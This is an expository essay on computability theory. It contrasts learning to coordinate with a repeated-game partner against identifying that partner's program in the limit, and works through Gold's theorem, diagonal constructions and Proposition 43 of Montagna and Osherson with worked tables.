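# Learnability without identifiability: coordinating with a partner whose program cannot be inferred

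## What is the difference between coordinating with a player and identifying its program?

Learning to coordinate is a problem on the border between game theory and computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what computer programs can and cannot do. Two players repeatedly play a simple game in which each picks one of two options without knowing the other's current pick, and both aim to pick the same one. In *Learning to Coordinate; a Recursion Theoretic Perspective*, Montagna and Osherson (1999) call the players Sam and Sally. Each day, Sam and Sally choose between noon and 6:00 using only the record of past choices.

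If Sam and Sally always choose the same time after some weeks, this does not show that each has worked out how the other decides. Montagna and Osherson proved that a player can learn to coordinate with every partner in some class even though no procedure can infer the partners' programs. They also proved that a procedure can sometimes infer every partner's program even though no player can learn to coordinate with them all. Both theorems depend on exact definitions of the two tasks.

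### Players, histories and the path of play

We write 0 for noon and 1 for 6:00. A *history* is the finite string of moves that one's partner has made so far, so 011 means that the partner chose noon on the first day and 6:00 on the next two. Before the first round the history is empty. A *player*, or strategy, is a deterministic rule that takes a history and returns the next move, so the same history always gets the same response. Sally's rule does not need her own past moves as a separate input, because she can reconstruct them from Sam's. Her first move was her response to the empty history, her second was her response to Sam's first move, and so on.

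Players here are computable unless stated otherwise, meaning that some *program*, a piece of code, computes the player's rule. A player can have more than one program, because very different code can return the same move after every history.

Some programs never finish. The standard cause, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, is a search with no upper limit. A program that looks for the least number with some property halts if such a number exists and runs forever if none does. Similarly, a player that searches an endless list for a rule that fits its partner's past moves may never return a move. A *total player* is a computable player that returns a move after every possible history. A *partial player* is a computable player that may run forever on some histories.

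The two rules determine the whole game. If *s* is Sam's rule and *t* is Sally's, Sam opens with *s*(empty) and Sally with *t*(empty). Then Sam applies *s* to Sally's opening move while Sally applies *t* to his, and so on forever. The resulting sequence of paired moves is the *path of play*. For example, Sam might open with 0 and then repeat Sally's move from the day before, while Sally plays 1 until Sam has played 1 twice and then plays 0 forever.

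| Round | History Sam sees | Sam plays | History Sally sees | Sally plays | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 0 | (empty) | 1 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 01 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 111 | 1 | 011 | 0 | no |
| 5 | 1110 | 0 | 0111 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | 11100 | 0 | 01110 | 0 | yes |

From round 5 on, both play 0. Sally's rule also covers histories that never come up in this game. If Sam had played 0 every day, she would have played 1 every day, and they would never have met. That response is *off the path*, meaning it is part of her rule but she never uses it in the actual game. In six rounds, Sally responds to only six of the 63 possible histories of five moves or fewer.

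### Coordination

Two players *coordinate* if play never stalls and their moves agree in all but finitely many rounds. Sam and Sally in the table coordinate, with two misses. Any finite number of misses is allowed, and neither player has to know when the last one has happened. In round 3, for example, Sam could not have known that a miss was coming. A partial player can coordinate if the histories on which it runs forever never occur in the actual game. If one does occur, play stalls and coordination fails, however often the players agreed before.

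Coordination is symmetric, although Montagna and Osherson say that one player "learns" the other. The definition depends only on whether the two sequences of moves agree. If Sam coordinates with Sally, then Sally coordinates with Sam, even if Sally always plays 0 and only Sam has adjusted. Every total player also coordinates with a copy of itself, because the two copies make the same first move and then, seeing the same history, keep making the same moves.

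Despite these two properties, coordination is not transitive, so players do not always sort into groups whose members all coordinate with each other. Montagna and Osherson give the simple example of a player that opens with 0 and then copies its partner's first move forever. It matches a partner who always plays 0 in every round, and a partner who always plays 1 in every round after the first. It therefore coordinates with both partners, but they disagree in every round when they play each other.

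The theory deals with sets of partners because coordinating with a single total partner is trivial, since a copy of that partner will do. A set of players is a *learnable class* if one computable player coordinates with every member. The set containing just "always 0" and "always 1" is learnable because the copier coordinates with both. A *coordinator* is a player judged by the set of partners it coordinates with. *On Learning to Coordinate* (Case, Jain, Montagna and colleagues, 2003), a sequel to the 1999 paper, uses this term.

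A learnable class can be infinite. A player is *blind* if its moves do not depend on what its partner does, and one infinite learnable class consists of all blind players that eventually settle on one move. Sam's rule from the table, repeating the partner's last move, coordinates with every player in this class, because his moves match the partner's from one round after the partner settles. The same rule does badly against a blind player that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, because from round 2 on the partner's last move is always the wrong one to play. Playing the opposite of the partner's last move would work against the alternating player but fail against every player that settles.

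### Identification in the limit

The other task, identifying a player's program, goes back to E. Mark Gold's *Language identification in the limit* (1967), which concerns languages, but the idea applies directly to players. An identifier receives facts of the form "after this history, the player makes this move". The facts arrive one at a time, in an order that eventually reaches every history: the empty history, then 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. After each fact, the identifier outputs a program as its current guess. It *identifies* the player if from some point on it always outputs the same program and that program computes the player, meaning it returns the player's move after every history, including those the identifier has not yet received. A set of players is an *identifiable class* if a single computable procedure identifies every member.

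A single player is again easy to identify, because a procedure can ignore the data and output a correct program from the start. The identifier again can't tell when it has succeeded. Even after it has found its final program, the next fact could, for all it knows, refute it.

For example, the procedure needs at most three facts to identify a player from the class containing "always 0", "always 1", and the copier that opens with 0. The first fact is the player's response to the empty history. If it is 1, the player is "always 1"; if it is 0, the other two candidates remain. The second fact, the response to history 0, does not separate them because both play 0. The third fact, the response to history 1, separates them because the copier plays 1 and "always 0" plays 0.

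Suppose Sam's partner is one of the two remaining candidates, and Sam plays 0 in every round. He always matches his partner, whichever candidate it is. History 1 never arises, so he never learns the fact that would tell the two apart, and he doesn't need it to coordinate.

| | Identifying a player | Coordinating with a player |
|---|---|---|
| Data seen | The response to every history, sooner or later | The responses along one path of play |
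| Output required | Programs, from some point on always the same correct one | Moves, from some point on always the same as the partner's |
| Do the learner's own moves affect the data? | No, the learner makes none | Yes, the learner's moves form the histories to which the partner responds |

Judging by these rows, coordination looks easier than identification because the learner needs only the next move on one path, but harder because its data are poorer and it cannot undo its moves. Sam could play 1 on the first day to find out whether his partner copies him. If it does, he has committed it to 1 permanently and can no longer find out how it would have responded to a 0. An identifier sees both responses without committing the partner to either move.

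### Code, rule and moves

"Knowing how one's partner plays" can mean knowing its source code, its full input-output rule (its response to every history), or its moves on the actual path of play. The code determines the rule, and the rule, together with one's own moves, determines the path. But the path does not determine the rule, and the rule does not determine the code. Coordination requires knowing only the moves on the path from some round on, whereas identification requires knowing the whole rule. The rule must be given as a program because a procedure could never finish writing out a table of responses to infinitely many histories. Any program that computes the rule is good enough, even if the partner runs a different one.

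Asking for the partner's own code would be hopeless, and more data would not help. Every computable function has infinitely many programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to make them by "padding": take one program and insert steps that add a number and then subtract it again, with a different number for each new version. All the versions return the same move after every history. A procedure that works from responses alone receives exactly the same data from each of them and therefore makes the same guesses for each of them, so it cannot end on the right text for more than one. (Behaviour here means moves. If Sally could also time how long Sam's program takes, she might tell some of the versions apart.)

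People sometimes confuse this with a different obstacle, the shortage of data at any given moment. Edward F. Moore proved in 1956 that no finite series of experiments can identify an unknown machine, even one with finitely many states, as Fields (2012) recounts in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*. The rule the experimenter infers may be only part of a larger machine's rule. Even if Sam has played 0 for a million rounds, Sally cannot rule out that he will play 1 from round 1,000,001 on. Moore's obstacle is why Gold required success only in the limit, where every response eventually appears, but padding remains an obstacle even there.

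Having a player's code also doesn't guarantee that we can answer general questions about its rule. Anyone with the code of a total player can run it on any history to find the move. But Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. So there is no general way to tell from the code whether a player always plays 0, whether two programs compute the same player, or whether a program computes a total player.

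### The diagonal construction

Most of the negative results in this area come from one device, an opponent built to always do the opposite of what a given player is about to do. For example, suppose the given player plays whichever move its partner has made more often so far, and 0 if there is a tie. The opponent's first move has to differ from this player's response to the empty history, its second move from the player's response to that first move, and so on.

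| Round | Opponent's past moves | Majority player | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The opponent is the blind player that alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The majority player never matches it, but many other players coordinate with it easily. The construction guarantees failure only for the player it started from.

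The same construction works against any total player, because we can always compute that player's next move and flip it. The resulting opponent is total and blind. A partial player may run forever at some stage, leaving no move to flip. In that case, we can extend the opponent's moves before that stage with 0s. This opponent is also total and blind, and the partial player runs forever against it. Hence no computable player, total or partial, coordinates with every total player, or even with every total blind player.

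Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces this argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for an inductive logic. Putnam argued that no method of prediction can both detect every computable pattern and be computable itself. Sterkenburg's version covers predictors that give probabilities. It constructs a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next digit at each step and choosing a digit to which the predictor gives at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it. The argument applies only to computable predictors. Sterkenburg also describes a weighted mixture of all computable probability measures that converges on every computable sequence, but no program can compute that mixture.

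A variant of the construction shows that no computable list contains every total player. A *computable list of total players* is a list whose *n*-th entry is a program for a total player, where the program can be computed from *n*. Given any such list, we can number the histories and define a new player that responds to the *n*-th history with the opposite of the *n*-th player's response. This new player is total and computable, but it is not on the list because it differs from each *n*-th player on the *n*-th history. Many smaller sets of total players do have computable lists.

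By contrast, it is easy to list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. Applied to that list, the diagonal construction still yields a program that appears at some place *k* on the list. But this program never returns a move after the *k*-th history, so the diagonal argument produces no contradiction when partial players are allowed.

### Programs that use their own code

We also need Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, which shows that one can write a program that uses its own code. More exactly, for any computable task with two inputs, a program text and some further data, there is a program that, given the data, carries out the task with its own text as the first input. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives two standard examples. One program prints its own text whatever the input, and another returns 1 if its input is its own text and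 0 otherwise.

The program can assemble its own text while it runs, which avoids the apparent circularity of the programmer needing the finished text before writing it. To do this, a program B takes a text *x* and some data. B first assembles the text of a new program, "run *x* with *x* itself as its first input", and then carries out the task on that new text and the data. When *x* is B's own text, B assembles "run B with B itself as its first input", which is exactly the program that is running.

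A player's strategy can therefore include the instruction "let *e* be the text of this program" and then use *e* like any other string. The player can run a copy of itself on a history that has not occurred, or check whether its partner's moves spell out *e* in 0s and 1s.

The recursion theorem does not guarantee that the resulting player is total, meaning that it returns a move on every history. In another form, the theorem is that for every computable way of rewriting programs, some program computes the same function before and after the rewriting. Suppose the rewriting swaps outputs, so that the new program plays 0 wherever the old one played 1, and 1 wherever it played 0. If a program returns a move on any history, the swap changes that move, so a program that computes the same function after the swap must run forever on every history. Anyone who builds a player with the recursion theorem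 therefore has to show separately that the player is total.

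## How can a player coordinate with a class whose programs no one can infer?

Proposition 43 in Montagna and Osherson's paper describes a class of partners that are easy to match after one opening move, but after the other, no single player can match them all. A player who makes the easy opening never encounters most of each partner's rule, which is the part that no procedure can infer.

### The class

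Take any computable sequence *h* of 0s and 1s, and write *h*(0), *h*(1), *h*(2) and so on for its digits. The *h*-player follows three instructions:

- Open with *h*(0).
- If the partner opened with 1, play 1 in every later round.
- If the partner opened with 0, play *h*(1) in round 2, *h*(2) in round 3 and so on, whatever the partner does from then on.

The class contains the *h*-player for every computable *h*. All its members are total, because a program for *h* can supply any digit.

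Suppose Sally is one of these players and Sam always plays 1. They may miss in round 1, if *h*(0) is 0, but from round 2 on they both play 1. Sam therefore coordinates with every member of the class with at most one miss, so the class is learnable.

For example, let *h*(*n*) be 1 if *n* is prime and 0 otherwise, so *h* begins 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The table shows Sally's moves when Sam always plays 1 and when he always plays 0.

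| Round | Sally, if Sam always plays 1 | Match | Sally, if Sam always plays 0 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | yes | 1 | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 1 | no |
| 5 | 1 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 6 | 1 | yes | 1 | no |

In the second game, only Sam's opening affects Sally. If he recognised the primes, he could match her from then on. But other members of the class play other sequences, and *h* can be any sequence that a program can produce.

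### Gold's theorem

The proof that no procedure identifies every *h*-player starts from Gold's theorem that no computable procedure identifies every computable 0-1 sequence. An identifier for sequences works like one for players, except that it receives the digits *h*(0), *h*(1), *h*(2) and so on, and a correct guess is a program that returns *h*(*n*) on every input *n*.

Suppose some computable procedure M did. M must return a guess after every finite string *s*, because *s* begins a computable sequence, for instance *s* followed by 0s forever.

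For every string *s*, there must also be a longer string beginning with *s* that makes M change its guess. The sequences *s* followed by 0s forever and *s* followed by 1s forever are both computable, so M has to end on a correct program for each, and no program computes both. If M kept the guess it made after *s* however the string continued, it would end on the same program for both.

We can find such a string by running M on the extensions of *s* one after another, shorter ones first. We start with the string 0 and search for an extension on which M's guess differs from its guess on 0. We then search for an extension of that new string on which the guess differs again, and continue forever. Every search ends, and each string begins with the previous one, so together the strings define a single infinite sequence *g*. This sequence is computable because we can find *g*(*n*) by continuing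 until the string has more than *n* digits. But M changes its guess infinitely often on *g*, so it does not identify *g*, contrary to what we supposed.

For example, one identifier always guesses that the last digit will repeat forever. After 0, it guesses "all 0s". Extending the sequence to 00 doesn't change this guess, but extending it to 01 changes it to "0, then all 1s". The guess changes again at 010 and at 0101, so *g* is the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. The identifier works on every sequence that eventually settles on one digit, but on *g* it makes a new guess after every digit.

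### From sequences to players

Suppose a computable procedure identified every member of Montagna and Osherson's class. We could then use it to identify every computable 0-1 sequence, as follows.

1. Read the digits *h*(0) to *h*(*n*). They determine the *h*-player's response to every history of *n* moves or fewer. The response to the empty history is *h*(0), the response to any history that begins with 1 is 1, and the response to a history of *k* moves that begins with 0 is *h*(*k*).
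2. Give these responses to the identifier for players, in the order in which it expects them. As more digits of *h* arrive, it receives the response to every history sooner or later.
3. Whenever it outputs a program *e* for a player, convert *e* into a program for a sequence: "on input *n*, run *e* on the history of *n* zeros and return its move".

If *e* computes the *h*-player, the converted program computes *h*, because the *h*-player's response to *n* zeros is *h*(*n*). Once the identifier for players settles on *e*, the converted program also stops changing. The combined procedure would therefore identify every computable 0-1 sequence, which Gold's theorem rules out. So the class is not identifiable, even though it is learnable.

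The identifier fails even though it receives far more data than Sam. The first six digits of *h* determine the responses to all 63 histories of five moves or fewer. Of these responses, 31 follow a history beginning with 1 and are always 1, so they reveal nothing about *h*. The other 32 are the first six digits of *h* with repeats, including sixteen copies of *h*(5). In six rounds, Sam sees six responses, and only the first depends on *h*. In the long run, the identifier receives every digit of *h*, while Sam still has only one.

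The identifier fails because it has to be computable. If we could decide whether any given program halts on any given input, we could go through a list of all programs and always guess the first one that returns every digit seen so far. Every wrong program ahead of the first correct one either returns a wrong digit somewhere or runs forever on some input, so we would eventually discard them all and settle on the correct one. A computable procedure cannot do this, because it cannot always tell a program that runs forever from a slow one. Deciding halting is more than the task requires. Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum showed that identifying all computable functions is an unsolvable problem of a strictly lower degree than the halting problem, as Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) report in their survey *Learning Recursive Functions*.

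A hint can also make up for the missing power. Zeugmann and Zilles prove Rolf Wiehagen's theorem that a computable procedure can identify every computable function if it also receives an upper bound on the position of a correct program in the list of all programs. A bound on the program's length also works, because it too leaves only finitely many candidates. The procedure strikes out a candidate as soon as it finds it returning a wrong value. It always guesses the program that runs all the remaining candidates side by side and returns the first answer. Because there are finitely many candidates, the procedure eventually stops striking them out. The candidates left by then never return a wrong value, and at least one of them always returns a value, so the final guess is correct.

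The same procedure works for players. An identifier that knows Sally's rule has a program of at most a million characters, and receives all her responses, will eventually settle on a correct program for her. The impossibility therefore holds only when the identifier knows no limit in advance on the length of the partners' programs. Starting with a low limit and raising it after each failure would not make identification possible, because if the limit is too low, the guessed program may run forever on some input, and the identifier cannot detect that.

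### Why exploring is fatal

If Sam opens with 0, he sees the rest of *h*, but he cannot coordinate with the whole class. After that opening, Sally plays *h* regardless of his later moves, so to match her he must predict *h* correctly in all but finitely many rounds. The diagonal construction, applied to Sam, gives a computable *h* on which he either misses in every round or stalls, and the class includes the *h*-player for that sequence.

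Every player that coordinates with the whole class must therefore open with 1. It then faces only two possible sequences of moves, 0111… and 1111…, although the class has infinitely many members. A player that opens with 0 sees all of *h*, one digit per round, but must choose each move before seeing that round's digit.

### Does a weaker standard of identification help?

The comparison so far holds identification to a stricter standard than coordination. Coordination allows any finite number of misses, whereas the identifier has to end on a program with no errors. The identifier also has to stop changing the text of its guess, even if it only swaps one correct program for another. We can relax either requirement, or both. *Comparison of identification criteria for machine inductive inference* (Case and Smith, 1983) studied standards of this kind. The table shows whether a computable procedure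 can meet each of them for all computable 0-1 sequences. The answers are the same for the class of *h*-players.

| | Guesses must settle on one program | Guesses may keep changing |
|---|---|---|
| Final guesses must be correct everywhere | impossible | impossible |
| Final guesses may have finitely many errors | impossible | possible |

The first case is an identifier M whose guesses may change forever, as long as all of them are correct from some point on. Jānis Bārzdiņš proved that this does not suffice. Zeugmann and Zilles give his proof for functions whose values can be any whole number, and it needs only a small change for 0s and 1s. The construction starts with any string *s*. It runs M's guess after *s* to compute the next digit, M's guess after *s*0 to compute the digit after *s*0, and so on with ever more 0s. All these programs run side by side until one of them outputs a digit.

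If none of M's guesses from *s* on ever returns an answer for the next digit, M fails on the sequence *s*000…. If one does, we add to *s* the 0s that led to that guess, followed by the opposite of its answer, or by a 0 if the answer is neither 0 nor 1. That guess is now wrong, and we repeat the procedure from the longer string. If every search ends, the result is a computable sequence on which M makes infinitely many wrong guesses.

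Now suppose the identifier must settle on one program, but that program may be wrong on finitely many inputs. Any procedure that met this standard could be turned into one that meets the previous standard. After each new digit, we can patch the guess so that it returns the correct digits on all inputs seen so far. Once the data have covered the last error, every patched program is correct, although its text changes with every digit. We have just seen that no procedure can meet the previous standard for all computable sequences, so none can meet this one either.

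Both results also hold for the *h*-players, because the conversion in step 3 above turns a program for the player into a program for *h* without increasing the number of errors.

Only the weakest of the four standards is attainable. Leo Harrington found a procedure that meets it, which Case and Smith reported. The procedure's guesses may change forever, and each may contain finitely many errors. After *n* digits, it outputs a program. On input *x*, that program runs each of the first *n* programs in the list of all programs for *x* steps on each of the first *n* inputs. It picks the first one that returns all *n* digits correctly in that time, runs it on *x*, and returns its answer. If no program qualifies, it returns 0.

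To see why this works, let *p* be the first correct program in the list. Each program before *p* returns a wrong digit or no digit somewhere, so none of them qualifies once *n* is large enough. If *x* is also large enough, *p* has time to return the *n* digits, so the guess is *p*'s answer, which is correct. The guess can be wrong only for the finitely many smaller *x*.

Harrington's procedure also works on the responses of any total player, so it covers the whole class. But it wouldn't help Sam choose his moves. If its guesses were all right about the next digit from some point on, he could use them to coordinate with every total blind player, and the diagonal construction shows that no computable player does that. So for some sequences, infinitely many of the guesses are wrong about the next digit or return nothing. An observer would always hold a program that is right about all but finitely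 many of Sally's responses, but couldn't tell which responses it gets wrong.

The same boundary appears when a learner must infer probabilities from random data. *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit* (2017) reports that Bienvenu, Figueira, Monin and Shen proved that no computable learner eventually outputs only correct programs for every computable probability measure, even if it may keep changing programs. They also proved an analogue of Harrington's theorem for such measures.

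Letting the identifier flip coins does not help either, even if we require just a 1/*n* probability that its programs are all correct from some point on. Zeugmann and Zilles report Leonard Pitt's proof that such identifiers are exactly as powerful as teams of *n* identifiers without coins, where only one member has to succeed. They also report a result of Karlis Podnieks's that implies each larger *n* allows some new set of functions. If some *n* were enough for all computable functions, a larger *n* could add nothing, so no *n* is enough. This also holds for 0-1 sequences, because we can encode any function *f* as a sequence of yes-or-no answers to questions of the form "is *f*(*x*) equal to *y*?".

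### Is the class rigged?

An obvious objection is that Montagna and Osherson put all the difficulty in *h*, which Sam never has to deal with. One might say that he has learned to coordinate only with partners that become easy when they play with him.

The description is accurate, but in every example of this kind, whatever cannot be inferred about the partner must lie off the path of play. This is because a player that coordinates with its partner predicts the partner's moves on the path from some round on. The result is about the difference between a partner's whole rule and the part of it used in the game.

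The example doesn't require Sam's first move to determine whether Sally plays *h*. Suppose instead that Sally plays 1 until Sam first plays 0, then plays *h* from the next round on. Sam can coordinate with every such player in every round by always playing 1, but an identifier must still handle every computable *h*. With such a partner, Sam can never safely experiment. If he first plays 0 in round 1,000,000, the diagonal construction gives an *h* on which he fails from then on.

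We also don't need *h* to range over all computable sequences. Bārzdiņš's theorem, in the form that Zeugmann and Zilles prove, uses two sets that are each identifiable, though their union is not. One contains the sequences that are 0 from some point on, which we can identify by always guessing that only 0s will follow. The other contains self-describing sequences. In a version for 0s and 1s, each of these begins with *e* 1s and then a 0, where *e* is the number of a program that computes the whole sequence, so an identifier only has to count the 1s.

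No computable procedure M identifies the union of the two sets. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program can use its own number *e* to output *e* 1s and a 0, then continue with the search against M described above. If every search ends, the sequence describes itself and M makes infinitely many wrong guesses on it. If some search never ends, M fails on a sequence that is 0 from some point on. The *h*-players for these two sets therefore form a learnable class that is not identifiable.

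Sam has no general method for getting along with partners he cannot figure out, because he has to know in advance which opening is safe. The complaint has more force against a reading of the theorem that credits him with such a method. Consider the mirror-image class, whose members play 0 forever if the partner opened with 0 and play out *h* if the partner opened with 1. "Always 0" coordinates with all of them. But no computable player coordinates with both classes, since whichever move it opens with, it fails with some partner in one of them. Sam succeeds with the original class because his rule happens to suit it, and he could not have learned this in time from anything he observes in the first round.

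### Winning without learning the master's strategy

A similar separation occurs in games where the learner watches someone else play. Case, Ott and colleagues (1998), in *Learning to Win Process-Control Games Watching Game-Masters*, studied games in which winning essentially means keeping a process under control. In some of these games, a machine given a complete program for the game cannot find a winning strategy, even in the limit. It may be able to learn one if it can also watch masters, which are agents that play a winning strategy.

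Case and colleagues found that a machine can sometimes learn a program for some winning strategy from masters even when it cannot learn a program for the master's own strategy. This happens both with arbitrary masters and with masters selected for their usefulness as teachers. Selected masters are strictly more helpful than arbitrary ones, and a machine can learn strictly more from *m* + 1 masters than from *m*.

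The separation is possible because a game can have many winning strategies and the learner needs only one. Kummer and Ott (1996), in *Learning Branches and Learning to Win Closed Games*, had already connected learning to win with learning an infinite branch of a tree. A tree may also have many infinite branches, and the learner needs only one of them.

A toy game shows how a learner can win without being able to identify every master's strategy. In each round, a controller chooses setting 0, 1 or 2. Setting 2 overheats the machine and loses the game, while 0 and 1 are equally safe. The master chooses between 0 and 1 by following some computable sequence *h*. By Gold's theorem, no computable procedure can identify the strategies of all such masters, even by watching them forever, but a learner that always chooses 0 wins whatever *h* is. This game is much easier than the ones Case and colleagues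 had in mind, because knowing its rules is enough to win.

This game has no door, and the learner sees the master play a new digit of *h* in every round. The learner can ignore these digits because it only has to keep the machine from overheating. In the coordination game, Sam must match whatever is on the path of play, so the part of the program that cannot be inferred has to stay off it.

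## How much of a partner's strategy does successful play reveal?

Sam matched every *h*-player without learning anything about *h*, but he never tried to work out what his partner was doing. A player that tests hypotheses about its partner against past play can also coordinate while staying wrong about most of the partner's rule.

### Working through a list

Suppose Sam knows that Sally's rule is somewhere on a computable list of total players. By Montagna and Osherson's Proposition 6, he can coordinate with her wherever on the list she is. In a simplified version of the method, he takes three steps in every round:

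1. Reconstruct his own past moves from Sally's.
2. Go down the list and compute how each candidate would have responded to those moves. Stop at the first candidate that would have played exactly as Sally has.
3. Play the move that this candidate would make next.

Each check ends because every candidate is total, and the search ends because Sally's own entry always fits.

If Sally's entry is at position *n* in the list of candidates, counting from 0, she and Sam miss at most *n* times. After a miss, the candidate Sam was using no longer fits the record, so he never uses it again. Sally's entry never makes a wrong prediction, so only the *n* candidates ahead of it can fail this way. This limit holds however Sally reacts to Sam's moves, because each candidate is a complete rule and Sam checks it against the history she has actually seen.

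If the partner is not on the list, the search may go on forever. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* uses a version without a search for Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins when the two moves match and the other wins when they differ. The player who wants a match moves on to the next candidate after each loss, whether or not that candidate fits the record. This method returns a move after every history. If the opponent's strategy is on the list, the player reaches the right candidate after at most *n* losses and never loses again, even though the opponent is trying to avoid a match.

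Sam can miss many times if his partner is far down the list, but voting reduces the number of misses. Zeugmann and Zilles describe the halving algorithm, which Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds invented for predicting sequences. If Sam has 1,000 candidates, he can compute the next move of every candidate that still fits and play the majority's choice. Each miss eliminates at least half of those candidates, so he misses at most nine times, compared with up to 999 with the first method.

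An infinite list of candidates has no majority, so Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks, in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, give each candidate a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and predict the value whose supporters have the greatest total weight. Each error removes about half of the remaining weight, but the correct candidate's weight always remains, which limits the number of errors. If the correct candidate is in position *n*, well-chosen weights give a limit of log₂ *n* plus smaller terms. With the simple weights 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), a partner in position 1,000,000 causes at most 40 errors. The theorem is about sequences, but the bound also holds for coordination, because an error removes weight in the same way when the partner reacts. On some lists no predictor can do much better. Freivalds and colleagues construct a list on which every predictor makes more than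 log₂ *n* − 3 errors on at least one of the entries up to position *n*.

A voting player never has to choose one hypothesis. After it stops making mistakes, many candidates may remain that agree about every move on the path of play but disagree about everything else.

### Coordinating on a false hypothesis

Suppose Sally plays 1 until Sam first plays 0, after which she plays 0 forever. Sam uses the first method, with a list of three candidates: "always 1", "always 0" and Sally's rule. The table shows what happens with the candidates in that order (list A) and with "always 0" moved to the top (list B).

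| Round | List A: Sam's hypothesis | Sam | Sally | List B: Sam's hypothesis | Sam | Sally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always 1 | 1 | 1 | always 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | always 1 | 1 | 1 | always 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | always 1 | 1 | 1 | Sally's rule | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | always 1 | 1 | 1 | Sally's rule | 0 | 0 |

With list A, Sam matches Sally in every round but keeps the false hypothesis "always 1" forever. Of the 63 histories of five moves or fewer, 57 contain a 0, and the hypothesis is wrong about Sally's response to every one of them. More rounds don't help, because Sam plays 1 as long as he expects a 1, and Sally keeps playing 1 as long as he does, so they never reach a history that would refute the hypothesis.

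An identifier that works through the same list doesn't get stuck on a wrong guess. Gold proved that a procedure can identify every function on a computable list of total functions by always guessing the first one that fits the data. Freivalds and colleagues point out that this procedure changes its guess at most *n* times on the function in position *n*. On list A, it drops "always 1" as soon as it receives Sally's response to the history 0, the second fact in the usual order. Any class of players contained in a computable list is therefore both learnable and identifiable, but a player that coordinates with the class may still never find the right program.

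With list B, Sam misses twice and ends up with the correct hypothesis. His misses give him information that he never gets with list A, but the record still doesn't prove his hypothesis correct. Sally's moves in this game are 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and a blind player that opens with 1 and then always plays 0 would have made the same moves. If that player had been ahead of Sally's rule on the list, Sam would have stopped at that player.

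### A program for the path

Although Sam may never find a program for Sally's rule, coordination always yields a program for the moves that she makes in their game. Let C be any computable player that coordinates with some partner, and let round *N* be the last round in which they miss. From round *N* + 1 on, the partner's moves are the same as C's, and C computes its moves from the partner's past moves. The following program therefore outputs all the partner's moves in order:

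- For rounds 1 to *N*, output the partner's recorded moves.
- For each later round, run C on everything output so far and output C's response.

The program doesn't need the partner's code. It never stalls, because it runs C only on histories that actually occur in the game, and C returns a move for each of them.

An observer of the game can write such a program from the record up to the latest miss and rewrite it after each new miss. There are as many revisions as misses, so the number of revisions is finite, and the final version is correct. The same argument proves Theorem 1.2 in the survey by Freivalds and colleagues, which states that if a computable predictor makes at most n errors on a function, some procedure identifies the function with at most n changes of guess. Their proof also uses a program that replays the recorded values and then runs the predictor on its own output.

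In the first example of this kind of game, Sam opened with 0 and then repeated Sally's last move, while Sally played 1, 1, 1 and then 0 forever. They failed to match in rounds 1 and 4. Before the game, the observer's program is just Sam's rule running on its own output, which gives 0 forever. After round 1, it becomes "output 1, then keep repeating the last move". After round 4, it becomes "output 1, 1, 1, 0, then keep repeating the last move", which remains correct from then on.

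Since there are only two possible moves, Sally's move is the opposite of Sam's in any round they miss, so the observer doesn't need the recorded moves. Anyone who knows Sam's rule can generate Sally's infinite sequence of moves by running the rule on the output so far and flipping the result in rounds 1 and 4. If a pair never misses, either player's rule alone is enough to generate the whole game.

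So if no procedure can identify a learnable class, the difficulty lies entirely in the responses off the path, as with the *h*-players of Proposition 43. By round 21, for example, Sally has seen only one of the 1,048,576 possible histories of 20 moves, and the program for the path gives no information about how she would respond to the others.

The program is also specific to the pair of players. If Sally plays the same rule against someone other than Sam, the path may change as soon as the newcomer makes a different move from Sam's. Bayesian players, who predict from probabilities over their partner's possible strategies, can also predict the path well and still be wrong about the rule.

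### Partners that do not react

A blind player has no hidden responses because its moves don't depend on the history. In round 5, for example, it makes the same move after all sixteen histories of four moves. A program that produces the path therefore needs only a small conversion to become a program for the whole rule.

Every learnable class of blind players is therefore identifiable. Suppose C coordinates with every member of such a class. An identifier eventually receives a member's responses to the empty history, 0, 00, 000 and so on, which are the member's moves in rounds 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on against any partner. The identifier runs C on these moves, records the misses, and builds the program for the path as above. It then converts this into a program for a player that, after a history of *n* moves, returns the path program's output number *n* + 1. After the last miss, the program is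 correct and no longer changes.

A class that is learnable but not identifiable must therefore contain partners that react to what the coordinator does. These partners need not react much, since the *h*-players react only to the opening move.

The program for the path also explains why Sam, by working through a suitable list, can coordinate with any class of blind players that a total coordinator can. Zeugmann and Zilles report a theorem of Bārzdiņš that a total computable predictor can succeed on a class of sequences exactly when some computable list of total functions contains the class. We have already seen that such a list is enough. To get a list from a total predictor, we take every finite string *s* in turn and write the program "output *s*, then keep running the predictor on the output so far". All these programs are total because the predictor always returns a value. If the predictor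 succeeds on a sequence, the sequence is computed by the program whose *s* is the part of the sequence up to the predictor's last error.

For partners that react, *On Learning to Coordinate* uses the same enumeration technique to give a standard form for the classes that total computable coordinators can learn. The result is meant only for insight, because a coordinator's standard form can need infeasibly more computation than the original.

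### The cost of finding out more

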